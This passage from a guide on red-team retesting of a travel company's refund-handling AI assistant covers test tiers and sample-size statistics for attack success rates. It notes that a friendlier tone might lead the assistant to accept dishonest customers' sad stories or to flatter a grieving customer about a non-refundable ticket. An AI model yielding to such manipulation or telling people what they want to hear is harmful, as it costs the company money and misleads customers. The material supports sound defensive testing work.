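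PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires penetration tests of a company's internal and external defences at least once a year and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications (version 4.0.1, 2024). This rule could apply to the travel company if its refund tool handles card data, but a penetration test doesn't replace red teaming.

The travel company can borrow from all three by testing only what a change affects, agreeing in advance which tests go with which planned changes, and running a full round every year even if nothing seems to have changed. It should be careful with the exemption for planned changes. Schnurr notes that AI providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and a broad definition leaves less to reassess later. Developers who want to avoid retests would have the same incentive to call every prompt edit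 "routine maintenance". The FDA's model is harder to abuse because an outsider approves the plan and its tests before the manufacturer can use the plan.

### Three tiers of retesting

The company could match the amount of testing to the change with three tiers:

- **Regression set.** After every change, software replays the stored attacks several times each and runs the ordinary tasks.
- **Fresh automated attacks.** After a material change, an automated attacker writes new attacks for the scenarios that the change could affect.
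- **Human scenarios.** People test the release when it brings a new kind of user or harm, when it alters behaviour that no program can judge, or when testers feel uneasy about results that look good.

The regression set takes little effort to run, but it contains old attacks, so passing it isn't enough to approve a material change. The tiers would apply to the three changes at the travel company as follows.

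| Change | Regression set | Fresh automated attacks | Human scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt asks for friendlier replies | Yes | A short run with dishonest customers | A few conversations with the distressed customer |
| The supplier retires the model | Yes, on both models | All scenarios, on both models | The most harmful scenarios, and those no program can judge |
| The ceiling rises from $200 to $2,000 | Yes, plus direct calls to the refund tool | Scenarios that end in a refund, with more attempts | New scenarios about expensive bookings |

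The friendlier tone justifies a short test run, even though it looks like the least important of the three changes and many teams would release it without testing. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour were largely about tone, and an assistant that tries harder to please may accept a sad story in place of a doctor's note. The run would show whether dishonest customers now succeed more often. Testers would also check whether the assistant tells a grieving customer what they want to hear about a non-refundable ticket.

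The new model requires the most retesting, because almost every earlier result depended on the old one. Only the results from tests of the surrounding code still apply. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, and one with a better published score may not resist the attacks that matter to the company.

If code enforces the limit and the system prompt doesn't mention it, raising the limit doesn't change what the model reads. The measured success rate may still be accurate, but the expected loss from 1,000 dishonest customers at a 1% success rate could rise from $2,000 to as much as $20,000. The company may therefore have to reopen findings it decided not to fix. The higher limit could also attract more persistent attackers, such as outsiders who switch addresses after ten emails, so the testers should revise the threat model before they choose the number of attempts.

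### How many attempts a comparison takes

Testers can confirm that a repair holds by replaying one attack repeatedly. They need more tests to compare the overall attack success rates of two versions, because both rates contain sampling error.

Suppose the old version's rate is 2% and the company wants to know if a new version has raised it to 5%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number of independent attempts per version is:

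*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 2% and 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so the company should plan for about 590 attempts per version, or 1,180 in total.

| Rise from 2% to | Independent attempts per version |
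|---|---|
| 3% | 3,830 |
| 4% | 1,140 |
| 5% | 590 |
| 10% | 140 |

With only 100 attempts per version, the company would miss a rise from 2% to 5% about four times in five, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the rate had stayed the same. Reporting the range of differences that fit the results is more informative. If 12 of 590 attacks succeeded against the old version and 15 of 590 against the new one, the 95% interval for the change in success rate would run from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 2.2. A rise of 3 points would then be unlikely, but a rise of 2 points would still be plausible.

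Attempts clustered in a few scenarios provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts, so the company would need more than 590, preferably spread over more scenarios.

Pairing can reduce the number of attacks needed. The company runs each attack once against each version and looks only at the attacks that gave different results, because an attack that works on both or neither doesn't show which version is weaker. The size of the reduction depends on how many of the attacks that worked on the old version also work on the new one.

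| Old successes that also work on the new version | Attacks needed, each run on both versions |
|---|---|
| All of them | 260 |
| Half of them | 430 |
| No more than chance would produce | 590 |

In the best case, every attack whose result differs between versions works only on the new one, and the company would need about 260 attacks, or 520 runs across the two versions. In the worst case in the table, pairing saves no runs. Even identical versions will give different results on some attacks, because results vary from run to run.

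Running identical attacks against each version suits the regression set. For fresh attacks, the company can pair the scenarios instead, giving the automated attacker the same goal and number of tries against each version.
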